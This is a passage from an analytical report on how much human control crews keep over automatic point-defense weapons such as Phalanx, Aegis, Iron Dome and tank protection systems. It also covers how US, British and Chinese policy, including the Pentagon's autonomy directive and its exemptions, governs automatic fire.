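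Software can also classify the picture. A learned classifier, which engineers train on labeled examples instead of programming with explicit rules, can use differences in shape that a radar track doesn't contain. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) examined how camera labels and motion rules might work together against uncrewed attack boats near ports. The study replaced the end of some recorded tracks of ordinary vessels with a simulated attack. It assumed that a camera had labeled the boat as an ordinary type, such as recreational, and compared the boat's motion with limits for that type.

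A limit on how fast a boat may close on the port flagged 94% to 95% of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by boats labeled recreational. A limit on speed alone flagged only about 12%, since pleasure boats often go that fast. The study also tried statistical models fitted to normal traffic. The best of these flagged about 80% of the same attacks and raised more false alarms than the closing-speed limit. These results give only limited support for fixed rules, because a closing-speed limit is well suited to detecting a straight attack run. The tracks also came from the vessels' own position broadcasts instead of radar.

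The false alarms are more troubling. Using both limits, the system flagged 4.9% of ordinary encounters and 12.3% of those with recreational boats. At 4.9%, 100,000 harmless tracks would produce 4,900 false alarms, compared with 10 in the earlier example. Raising the speed limits would reduce that number but miss more attacks. A port could accept this rate if an alarm only sends a guard to look, but not if the alarm is connected to a gun in automatic mode.

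Image classifiers could reduce such errors, but they are harder to test. A tester can check a speed threshold by trying speeds on either side of it. A classifier has no written threshold, so the tester has to sample images and hope they resemble what the system will encounter. Reifschneider cites research in which stickers on a stop sign caused a classifier to mistake it for a speed limit sign. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that target recognition software rapidly gets worse as weather worsens or clutter increases. In 2017, they considered machine learning in weapons still experimental because its behavior was hard to predict.

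Examples of the real threat are also scarce. Only 300 of the 71,501 labeled vessels in Reifschneider's image collection are uncrewed attack craft. There were no public radar tracks of attack boats, so to detect them by their motion, the study modeled normal traffic and looked for departures from it.

One way to limit the risk is to rely less on the classifier. In Reifschneider's design, the camera label only selects which fixed limits apply, and a boat can trigger an alarm whatever its label. Selecting limits by vessel type helps with ferries, which normally approach a port fast. In the study, a single closing-speed limit for all vessels flagged 12 of 151 ferry encounters. But for recreational boats at 15 to 20 knots, switching to the single limit reduced detection by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Most of the detection came from the motion rule, which engineers can test directly.

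## What do the crews of Phalanx, Aegis, Iron Dome and tank protection systems still decide?

People decide when each system may fire automatically. An Aegis captain can allow automatic fire against one kind of missile and require approval for everything else. A tank crew can do little more than switch its protection system on or off. Phalanx and Iron Dome crews have more control than a tank crew but less than an Aegis captain, though public accounts conflict on whether a soldier presses a button for each Iron Dome launch.

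### Phalanx

A Phalanx crew controls the gun from a local panel or from a second panel in the combat information center, the room where officers direct a fight. The gun has a manual and an automatic mode, and the computer identifies the threats in both. The main difference is that in manual mode the computer then displays a recommendation and an operator fires the gun, while in automatic mode the gun fires without the operator.

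An operator in manual mode can therefore reject a bad target, but gets no recommendation for a missile that the computer has wrongly dismissed. The infrared camera on newer mounts partly makes up for this, because an operator can also use it to find targets.

Besides the speed limits, the crew has to know the gun's safe firing arcs, the directions in which it can shoot without hitting its own ship. A mount turns 150 degrees to either side, which leaves 60 degrees that it can't cover. On a ship with only one mount, the officer who chooses the heading therefore also decides which attacks the gun can reach.

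A Phalanx operator can break off an engagement with the hold-fire control, but has very little time to use it. The gun fires 75 rounds per second and typically uses 100 or more on a target, so a burst can be over in 1.3 seconds. An operator who needs two seconds to notice a mistake and react will be too late to stop that burst, but can prevent the next one. Holding fire works much better as a precaution, when the crew knows that a friendly aircraft is about to come close.

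It is hard to establish how often navies use the automatic mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen say they assume that close-in weapons normally run this way because they are the last line of defense. *Weapon Posture 1*, a US Navy course slide archived by the Federation of American Scientists, leaves automatic engagement to "command discretion". The slide describes a state of readiness for firing exercises or for when senior commanders order it, and its notes add that operators must still take further steps before any weapon can fire. Both sources could be right if crews usually set the gun to automatic when it is ready to fire but keep it ready for only a small part of a deployment.

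Crews of the land version of Phalanx must also keep track of friendly aircraft. The US Army first sent this version to Iraq in 2005 to protect bases from rockets and mortars, and those bases had their own helicopters and planes flying in and out. The computer can recognize a mortar shell without determining whether a helicopter is in the line of fire, so a person has to check that the line of fire is clear. The crew must know where friendly aircraft are before an attack begins, because there is little time to find out afterward. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at 200 meters per second and 45 degrees is in the air for 29 seconds, and the radar needs some of that time to track it. If an aircraft is in the way, someone has to choose between endangering it by firing and letting the shell land.

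### Aegis

Aegis crews make many more decisions, most of them long before an attack. The system's central computer controls the radar and weapons according to "doctrine statements", rules that link the properties of a track to a response. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, learned how crews write and use these rules on a visit to the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, which he describes in *Army of None* (2018). A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, confirms that crews enter doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions".

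Aegis has four settings for engaging a track:

- Manual: a person carries out the engagement.
- Semi-Auto: the computer works out part of the firing solution, meaning how to aim and time the shot, and a person decides whether to fire.
- Auto SM: the computer does more of the preparation, but despite the name a person still has to act before the missile launches.
- Auto-Special: the system fires at any track that meets the active rules, unless a person intervenes.

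A captain can use several settings at once, for example Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles. The Navy doesn't publish its doctrine statements, but an invented one could look like this in plain language:

> If a track is closing on this ship from the east, below 100 meters, faster than 200 meters per second, on a course that will pass within 500 meters of us, and gives no friendly IFF reply, engage it in Auto-Special once it is within 10 km.

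A missile skimming the waves from the east at 300 meters per second meets every condition. An airliner at 10,000 meters is too high, and a helicopter at 70 meters per second is too slow. A missile from the west is outside the sector, so the crew would have to respond to it manually. A friendly jet flying low and fast from the east with a broken transponder would meet every condition, and Aegis would fire at it. The captain could reduce that danger by narrowing the sector or keeping friendly aircraft out of it.

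The range in the rule also determines how long people have to act first. If the radar detects the slower missile at 25 km, the crew has 50 seconds to engage it manually before the automatic rule applies at 10 km. Against the faster missile, at 900 meters per second, they have about 17 seconds. Extending the range to 20 km would cut these times to about 17 and 6 seconds. Shortening it would give people longer to decide, but the ship might launch too late to hit the faster missile at a safe distance.

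Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training center, told Scharre that a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting doctrine months before a deployment. The board considers the region, the mission and the likely threats, and the ship's captain approves the result. The crew groups the doctrine statements into packages, some for ordinary conditions and others for saturation attacks, and can activate a whole package with one button.

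When the ship reaches its area, the crew tests the rules on local traffic with the weapons disabled. The key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch cuts the electrical path to the weapons, so nothing can launch even if a track meets every condition. A busy sea can provide thousands of harmless objects, which a firing range can't, and the crew can see which of them the system would have fired at without using any ammunition. Scharre points out, however, that the crew is testing against peacetime traffic, and a war would change what is in the air and how it flies.

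Only the captain may activate doctrine, unless the captain delegates this in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information center. When Galluch took command of the destroyer USS Ramage, he had 18 years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships.

Scharre watched a crew at the center fire simulated missiles in each setting. Launching took well under a minute in manual mode and less than half as long in Semi-Auto. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within "a handful of heartbeats". A ship with about 60 seconds to prepare a launch against the slower low-flying missile could probably manage in manual mode, but with 16 seconds against the faster one, even Semi-Auto might be too slow.

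Even in Auto-Special, the tactical action officer left the key in the safe position until Galluch gave the order, then turned it back as soon as the missile launched. In a final run, the crew destroyed a missile in flight after Aegis had launched it. Scharre took this as evidence that the crew had not surrendered its judgment to the machine. That seems right for a single target, because turning the key after a track has appeared amounts to approving the shot. But in a saturation attack the key would presumably stay in the firing position, because turning it for every missile would bring back the delay that Auto-Special removes. The crew could then only veto shots, and would have to notice the bad one among many.

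Galluch said he was comfortable sailing "for months at a time with no active doctrine", as long as one was tested and ready. He thinks manual control works well against one or two missiles, but becomes difficult when a watch of ten or twelve people is also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting patrol boats while cruise missiles arrive from several directions. He would reserve Auto-Special for that kind of emergency.

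### Who launches Iron Dome's interceptors?

Most accounts from people close to Iron Dome include a human decision. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes software that computes more than 800 possible intercepts for each threatening rocket within a few seconds. The software discards those that would break a restriction, such as a no-fire zone, then displays the best one for an operator to approve. The interceptor launches as soon as the operator approves. The operator can also pick a different plan or order a particular launcher to fire. The screen shows each rocket's origin, current position and probable landing point, along with the protected areas and the airspace where aircraft need extra care.

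Journalists who interviewed the crews give similar accounts. An operator named Elisha told Israel Today about having to decide "in a flash" which rockets to shoot down, and the magazine reported that a soldier pushes the firing switch. Lapidot (2016), who interviewed air defense commanders for the newspaper Israel Hayom, also wrote that a person has to press the launch button. Lieutenant Colonel Liran Cohen, who led the Iron Dome battalion, told Lapidot that the commander on duty had "full operational discretion" within the policy for the area. But Cohen added that the commander intercepts any target that meets the criteria, which sounds more like following a rule than weighing each case.

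Other accounts leave the operator out. Army Technology's *Iron Dome* describes a launch command that follows directly from the predicted impact point. Israel Defense's *The Dome vs. the Qassam* calls "the lion's share" of the process automatic. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that whether someone has to approve launches depends on the circumstances and the urgency of the threat. The Israeli military's profile of a battery, *Clear Skies Ahead* (2017), describes a commander tracking interceptors to make sure they hit, but not how they are launched.

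Automation has also spread to the choice of weapon. Israel can sometimes use either Iron Dome or a longer-range system against the same threat. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (2026) reports that software largely makes this choice, under an air force policy that accounts for interceptor stocks and which batteries are active.

Watts and Bode warn that the politics of defining autonomy make public information on such systems vague and sometimes contradictory. But these accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software can handle nearly every step and still need someone to press a button, and a brief technical summary could easily omit that step. Most likely, a soldier normally approves the launch, perhaps with a faster mode in reserve for large barrages.

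It is less clear whether this approval prevents many mistakes. On March 25, 2018, Iron Dome batteries fired at machine-gun bullets from a Hamas exercise in Gaza. They launched about 20 interceptors according to Gross's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, or 10 according to Ahronheim's (2018) *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defenses, blamed neither human nor technical error. He said the military had made the system more sensitive because of unrest at the border. The radar classified the gunfire as a rocket heading for the community of Zikim.

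Zitun's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* quotes Haimovich as saying, "We had five seconds to decide." If so, people approved these launches without catching the mistake. They could press a button in that time but could hardly find evidence that the radar didn't have. Haimovich also said he hadn't cared at the time whether the object was a rocket, a mortar shell or a bullet, since it was flying toward Israel like a rocket.

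The false launches hurt nobody directly, but they could have made the situation worse. Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions afterward, and Gross suggests the army may have wrongly believed Hamas had aimed its fire at Israel. In a similar incident in 2015, gunfire in Gaza set off one interceptor after upgrades had made the system more sensitive. The missile had to explode in midair once it became clear there was nothing to hit (Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015)).

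Defense officials told Lapidot that the 2014 war had vindicated keeping a person in the process, because only one of hundreds of interceptions was unnecessary. But nobody knows how many unnecessary launches the software would have made alone. The 2018 incident suggests that the most important human decision was how sensitive to make the system. Haimovich told reporters that in quiet times he would intercept threats that he would let pass in an emergency. A commander who expects hundreds more rockets has to save interceptors, since a battery has three or four launchers that each hold up to 20 interceptors, according to CSIS.

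Operators also choose how many interceptors to fire at each rocket, and Israel Defense reports that they sometimes launch more than one. If each interceptor has an independent 80% chance of success, firing two raises the chance of stopping the rocket to 96% (1 − 0.2²) but uses up the stock twice as fast.

### What Iron Dome's success rate measures

The best-known figures for Iron Dome are around 90%. The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome's success poses its own security threats* gives 90% for one barrage of 400 rockets, counting only rockets headed for residential areas. Brigadier General Daniel Gold, the system's founder, put recent success at 96% in The Week's *'Iron Dome had 96 pc success'* (2023). Such rates leave out the rockets that the system deliberately ignored, so they are much higher than the share of all rockets it shot down:

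| Fighting | Rockets intercepted | Share of all rockets | Share of those threatening populated areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 Gaza conflict | Over 400 | About 50% of 800, or 27% of 1,500 | No matching count |
| 2014 Gaza war | 735 | 16% of 4,500 | 92% of 800 |
| Later Islamic Jihad barrage | 380 | 39% of 975 | 97% of 392 |

The two results for 2012 use different counts of the rockets fired. The IDF gives more than 800, and Lapidot gives about 1,500. The figure of 392 for the Islamic Jihad barrage excludes rockets that fell in open fields or the sea.

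Leaving harmless rockets out of Iron Dome's success rate is reasonable, but the rate then depends on who decides which rockets were threatening. If Uzi Rubin's higher estimate of about 1,100 threatening rockets in 2014 is right, and Iron Dome still intercepted 735, its success rate falls from 92% to 67%.

The meaning of "intercepted" is also in dispute. DW explains that the interceptor explodes near the rocket instead of hitting it, and that falling debris remains a danger. The explosion might knock the rocket off course but leave its warhead intact. Theodore Postol, a missile expert at MIT, argued from videos of the 2012 and 2014 fighting that most interceptors failed to destroy the warhead, but Israeli officials and engineers rejected his claim. A survey of what landed could settle this, but not a count of explosions in the sky.

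Sirens and shelters also protect Israelis, so low casualties are weaker evidence of Iron Dome's effectiveness than they seem. People have 15 to 90 seconds to reach safety, depending on where they live. Haimovich himself told The Daily Beast that crediting Iron Dome alone was too simple (*How Israel's Freakish Air Defenses Stop Gaza's Rockets*).

Ynetnews' *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’* reports a success rate of over 99% in a war with Iran, but that figure covers all of Israel's air defenses and fighter pilots together, against both missiles and drones. A combined figure can hide a weakness against one type of weapon. A country that shot down all of 900 drones but only 90 of 100 ballistic missiles would have a 99% success rate.

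### Tank protection

Rockets reach a tank too fast for anyone to approve the intercepting shot, so automatic fire is the only useful mode for tank protection systems. The crew makes its decisions before and after the system fires.

Before the enemy fires, a tank's crew decides whether to turn the protection system on and where to take the vehicle. Drozd's crew also had to decide where to point the turret. Crews have fewer decisions to make with newer systems that cover all sides. After an enemy shot, the crew can decide whether to fire back. According to Leonardo DRS, Trophy reports the type of weapon it detected and where the shot came from to the crew and to the network linking the vehicle with other units.

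Designers appear to have made human supervision a condition of operation in one case, Trophy on an uncrewed vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite published details suggesting that the system shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its remote operator. The operator cannot stop an individual shot, but can turn the system off if it starts to malfunction.

The main danger is to people near the vehicle. Infantry often walk beside tanks for cover, and many protection systems fire explosives or fragments a short distance from the hull. Boulanin and Verbruggen list this risk to civilians and friendly troops among the reasons the United States has hesitated about such systems. Public descriptions of Russia's Arena, a successor to Drozd, usually give 20 to 30 meters as the safe distance for soldiers on foot. A soldier running at 3 meters per second needs about 8 seconds to cover 25 meters, which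 is too long to get clear once a rocket is in the air.

Armies can reduce the danger by keeping infantry farther from the vehicle, though the soldiers then lose some of its cover. Engineers can aim the blast away from the ground around the tank, or have the system ignore projectiles that will miss. A crew can also switch off part of the protection when soldiers are nearby. In 2022, experienced sergeants who tried the Israeli-designed Iron Fist on the Bradley, an American infantry carrier, asked that the vehicle's commander be able to put selected zones on standby while soldiers climb in or out (DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley*).

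If the commander puts the rear zone on standby, the system won't injure soldiers at the rear door, but it also won't stop a rocket from behind, which could kill the same soldiers if it hits the vehicle. The commander has to judge which danger is more likely in the next half minute. A crew has time to make this judgment about people and places, but not to make one about a rocket already in flight.

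The combat record of tank protection systems is encouraging but limited. Boulanin and Verbruggen found clear reports that Israel and Russia had used them in combat. Israel reported far fewer losses of armored vehicles in the 2014 Gaza war than in its 2006 war in Lebanon, and attributed this to Trophy, which reportedly caused no civilian casualties. However, the two wars involved different enemies and terrain, so Trophy was probably not the only reason. Its coverage also had a gap overhead, and on October 7, 2023, Hamas drones dropped explosives onto Israeli tanks.

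In fiscal 2022, the U.S. Army fired 39 times at an Abrams tank equipped with Trophy, sometimes with concrete walls, other vehicles or gunfire nearby. DOT&E reported that the system stopped most of the threats in basic conditions and that the tank's armor withstood the debris. The armor matters because even a successful interception can leave damage, as DOT&E's *Active Protection Systems (APS) Program* had warned in the 2018 review. The Bradley has thinner armor, so its Iron Fist system has to destroy a warhead more completely to protect the people inside.

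Iron Fist did poorly in its first American tests, and its makers redesigned it. It had improved by 2022 but still had deficiencies. The contractor changed the software and calibration so often during the tests that DOT&E could not assess the version soldiers would get. The Army planned to repeat the tests and decide in fiscal 2026, if it had the money, whether to release the system for 138 Bradleys. The Army also evaluated three systems for its wheeled Stryker vehicles and selected none.

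### Which systems fire automatically in normal use

Tank protection is the only one of the four that always fires without approval. Phalanx probably does so whenever its crew expects an attack. Aegis crews reserve automatic fire for emergencies, and Iron Dome crews appear to approve launches even under heavy attack. Aegis and Iron Dome, which normally need a person to act before they fire, are area defenses and could hit far more aircraft and people by mistake.

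| System | Does a person approve each shot in normal use? | How people supervise and stop it | Range | Who could be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | In manual mode only; automatic is probably usual when an attack is likely | An operator at a panel can hold fire, but often too late to stop the first burst | About 1.5 km | Crews of friendly aircraft and nearby ships; on land, also people on the ground |
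| Aegis | Yes, except in Auto-Special | The captain and watch can disable the weapons with a key or destroy a missile in flight | Over 100 km with its longest-range missiles | Military aircrews and airline passengers |
| Iron Dome | Probably yes, within seconds and under a set policy | Operators can reject or change a proposed launch | Up to 70 km | People under falling debris; aircraft near the interception |
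| Tank protection | No | The crew can switch it off between shots, but can't stop one | Usually tens of meters or less | Soldiers and civilians beside the vehicle |

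## What conditions do governments set for automatic fire?

The United States has the most detailed public rule on automatic fire, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It mainly sets out who must approve a weapon before the military develops or fields it, rather than listing permitted and forbidden weapons. Most autonomous weapons need senior review, but supervised systems that protect a crewed ship, vehicle or base from a sudden or overwhelming attack do not. Britain and China have published much looser positions, which allow the same defenses in other ways.

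### What the 2012 exemption excluded

The exemption in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is one sentence long, and almost every phrase in it excludes something:

- "Human-supervised" excludes weapons that nobody can stop after launch, such as the Harpy.
- "With the exception of selecting humans as targets" excludes a sentry gun that shoots at people approaching a fence. It doesn't exclude firing at an aircraft or boat with people inside.
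- "Local defense" excludes a shield over a whole region. An Aegis ship's automatic defense of itself qualifies, but automatic defense of ships scattered over 100 km probably doesn't.
- "To intercept" excludes striking first or striking back. A tank may destroy an incoming rocket automatically, but automatic return fire at the launcher would need senior review.
- "Time-critical or saturation attacks" excludes attacks that people have time to handle one by one, such as a single slow drone that the radar detects 25 km away.
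- "Static defense of manned installations" excludes unattended sites. It also excludes a gun truck that travels with a column to protect the other vehicles.
- "Onboard defense of manned platforms" excludes uncrewed boats and vehicles, as well as a ship that fires automatically on behalf of another ship.

The directive doesn't explain why there had to be people on the protected ship or base. One likely reason is that protecting their lives justifies some risk of a wrong shot. Another is that they are close enough to supervise the weapon and switch it off.

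Supervision is a weaker condition than it sounds. The 2023 wording requires operators to be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A Phalanx operator who is too late to stop the first burst but can prevent the next could meet that standard, if one mistaken burst counts as acceptable damage.

The time condition is also loose. The glossary in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) doesn't define "time-critical", "saturation" or "local defense". Forty slow drones may saturate a base with one operator but not a base with two, so on a literal reading, a base could qualify for the exemption because it is understaffed.

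### What changed in 2023

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anything except people | "Materiel", meaning equipment |
| Defense of crewed bases | Static defense | Static defense, including by a networked weapon located elsewhere |
| Defense of crewed ships and vehicles | Weapon on board | Weapon on board, networked or both |
| Defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Needs senior review | Exempt if they are deployed on operations |
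| Type of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same for crewed bases, ships and vehicles, but no such condition for uncrewed ones |

Changing "anything except people" to "materiel" makes little practical difference, because a crewed aircraft or boat can be a target under either wording. The other changes all widen the exemption.

A weapon no longer has to be on the ship or base it protects. A launcher on one ship can now defend another ship automatically without senior review, as long as this counts as local defense. The Pentagon kept the word "local" but set no maximum distance. A supervisor may now be far from the people under attack, or from the aircraft that a wrong shot would hit.

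The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader than the one for crewed ships. It requires an operator to supervise the weapon and limits the targets to materiel, but it doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or the defense to be local. It also uses the word "defending" where the rule for crewed ships uses "intercept". Suppose a speedboat approaches an uncrewed patrol vessel at 15 meters per second from 5 km away. An operator on shore has more than five minutes to decide whether to fire. A gun designed to fire automatically in that situation would still be exempt from senior review. The same gun on a crewed ship would need the review, since an attack by one slow boat is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack.

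The rule is looser where no crew is in danger, which seems odd. The Pentagon may have worried that an enemy would jam the radio link to an uncrewed vessel, leaving it unable to receive approval to defend itself. But jamming would also prevent the operator from stopping the gun, and the exemption depends on that supervision.

The 2012 directive required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not start choosing its own targets if communications failed. The Department of Defense dropped that wording in 2023 but kept a more general requirement that weapons finish engagements as their commanders intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator. The 2023 text extends this requirement from the timing of an engagement to its geographic area as well, making it one of the few limits that became tighter.

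The Pentagon played down the revision. Its news service reported that the core of the directive was unchanged (Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Michael Horowitz, who had written about these definitions with Scharre and then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change". That is fair of the directive as a whole but not of the exemption from senior review. In 2012, the exemption covered automatic fire only by weapons protecting people at the weapon's own location from an attack too fast or too large to handle individually. By 2023, the weapon could be somewhere else, and if it was defending an uncrewed vehicle, the exemption no longer required people to protect or a shortage of time.

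### What an exempt weapon still has to pass

A weapon needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must approve it before fielding. These officials check whether commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the weapon and whether its engagements stay within the intended time and area. They also check the testing, the training and the legal review.

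An exempt weapon skips both approvals, but most of the underlying requirements still apply. It must go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and its operators need training and clear controls. The service that buys it must have lawyers check that it complies with domestic and international law, and its users must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. Even under the Pentagon's recent push for faster counter-drone approvals, completed legal reviews still go to the department's General Counsel, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

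An exempt weapon avoids a check by senior officials outside the service that wants it. Among other things, these officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", a requirement that appears nowhere else in the directive in the same form. This may be their most important check for a gun that can't recognize a friendly aircraft. Testers must still look for unintended engagements by an exempt weapon, but no under secretary has to be satisfied with the results.

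The exemption applies to how a weapon is used, not to the weapon itself. If a commander took a gun that automatically defends a base and used it to attack enemy vehicles on its own, that use would need specific approval. A weapon that has passed senior review has to go through it again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, targets or operating environment beyond what the officials approved.

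Weapons outside the exemption can also skip senior review if the deputy secretary of defense waives it for an urgent military need. Lawyers must still examine the weapon. In 2012, the Department of Defense expressly excluded the legal review from such waivers. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but the 2023 directive requires the military services to conduct legal reviews in a separate section that the waiver doesn't cover.

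Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon applies these conditions, including whether the services interpret "local" and "time-critical" narrowly or generously. The directive calls for a written record whenever officials decide that a weapon is exempt. A department-wide working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service asks. The Pentagon has generally declined to discuss which weapons have gone through senior review or will do so, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). There is also some reason to doubt compliance with internal rules more generally, since a congressional watchdog found that weapons and other projects with AI don't always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*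 (2026).

A weapon that falls outside the exemption isn't illegal either. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the revision had turned a vague review into a procedure that officials could complete, without adding major new limits. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, saw it as a green light for commanders and project managers. American policy therefore requires less scrutiny of weapons that are bounded, defensive and time-critical, but it has never limited automatic fire to them.

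### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the defense secretary until September 3 to produce a new version of the directive and required a review of it every year after that.

No new text of the directive had become public by early December, so the 2023 exemption is the latest known wording. The Pentagon could have changed the directive without publishing it, but the Congressional Research Service explains that the defense secretary must by law notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days.

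The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It doesn't mention the exemption or senior review, though senior review is an obvious candidate for removal. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon that an operator supervises and can stop seems to meet that definition, even if the operator doesn't approve each shot. The new directive therefore seems unlikely to tighten the rules for point defense and more likely to relax those for other weapons. If the Pentagon abolished senior review, the exemption would lose its purpose, and a ship's gun and a searching munition would follow the same approval process.

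The Pentagon could also widen what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that approach, a change to the software connecting several launchers could need its own approval even if the launchers stayed the same.

Some members of Congress wanted the update to address accidents. Senator Gallego's office published a list of questions for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to answer by June 26. Among other things, Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops, and whether the department had assessed the risk of adversaries deliberately causing such incidents to turn host countries against US bases. A defense that identifies targets by their motion could be vulnerable to this, because an enemy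 might trigger it by imitating an attack.

Annual review could matter more than any single revision, because officials will now have to decide every year whether to change the directive's limits. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and made only one substantive revision in the next thirteen years, which widened the exemption.

### The Senate's proposed conditions

Congress could make some of these rules harder to change by putting them into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a set of them in June 2026 as part of its draft of the annual defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing senior review into law and require every covered system to have:

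- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to do it
- a way to intervene or end an engagement
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The draft also called for "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a phrase from a provision by Senator Mark Kelly (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

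Phalanx would probably already meet most of these conditions, since it has a hold-fire control and a manual mode. Tank protection systems fit less well, because a crew has no time to control the shot. To cover these systems, Congress or the Pentagon would have to interpret "manual control" loosely, for example as control over when the system is on.

The committee also wanted a central repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It could be especially useful for point defense, because test ranges can't provide enough harmless objects to reveal rare errors. When a Phalanx in manual mode recommends firing at a friendly helicopter and the operator refuses, nobody is hurt and the public never hears about it. Recording such cases would help show how often operators prevent mistakes. To calculate an error rate, the military would also need to count the harmless objects that its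 systems correctly ignored.

New testing rules would also depend on the people who carry them out. The committee gave the job of checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, whose budget the administration had just proposed cutting by two-thirds.

It was unclear in early December whether these provisions would become law. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include safeguards in the final bill. A new House text dated December 8, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has no section heading in its procurement and research titles that corresponds to the Senate committee's framework, although defense bills often put rules on AI in later titles. The procurement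 title does include a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones, so the House was preparing for more automatic defense whether or not the Senate's conditions became law.

### Britain and China

Britain has no list of exempt uses. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy paper from June 2022, the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. As an example, the ministry says that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need its defenses to open fire faster than a person could react.

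Under this approach, a Phalanx crew is sufficiently involved if it sets the gun's speed limits and safe arcs and switches on the automatic mode under threat. The policy is flexible enough to cover weapons nobody has thought of yet, but it gives little indication of what the ministry would refuse. For example, the crew of a radar-hunting munition also sets limits in advance, by choosing the search area and the type of radar, and the general wording gives no reason why that would be insufficient.

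British policy used to allow for ship guns by defining "autonomous" narrowly. Military doctrine from 2017 applied the word only to machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent. Phalanx follows a few fixed rules, so it counted as automated, as did practically every other existing weapon. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a workable definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

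In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China defined the weapons it considers unacceptable by five characteristics. Such a weapon is lethal, has no human control at any point in its task, can't be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. China would accept other weapons, even highly autonomous ones, if people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war.

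The paper doesn't make clear whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. If all five are required, the definition covers almost no weapon that a military would want, because an unstoppable weapon that kills regardless of its target would be nearly as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. Phalanx has only the first characteristic, and so do China's own automatic ship guns, such as the Type 730. Even a Harpy that nobody could recall would fall outside the definition, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn.

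Britain and China therefore accept automatic point defense, but neither makes defense or a shortage of time a condition of automatic fire. Britain mentions speed only as an example of when real-time supervision may be impractical, and China's list doesn't distinguish between attack and defense. Of the three governments, only the United States gives automatic weapons special treatment because they defend against a sudden attack, and in 2023 it dropped the requirement of a sudden attack for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles.

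## Why does it matter that the target is a munition and not a person?

A missile has nobody on board, cannot surrender and is already attacking. Shooting it down therefore raises few of the legal and moral problems of killing a person, which helps explain why governments accept automatic point defense. But the rules rarely cover only missiles. Broader terms, such as "materiel" or "military objectives", also cover aircraft, boats and vehicles with people inside.

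### What the law of war requires of a defensive shot

The law of war sets three main duties for attackers. They must tell military targets from civilians (distinction), avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality), and do what they can to reduce any civilian harm (precautions).

Stopping a missile can count as an attack under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy, even in defense. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes this law, therefore applies the treaty's duties for attacks to every strike by an autonomous weapon. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts close-in guns and tank protection systems as autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel never ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers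 the main rules on attacks binding on every country by custom.

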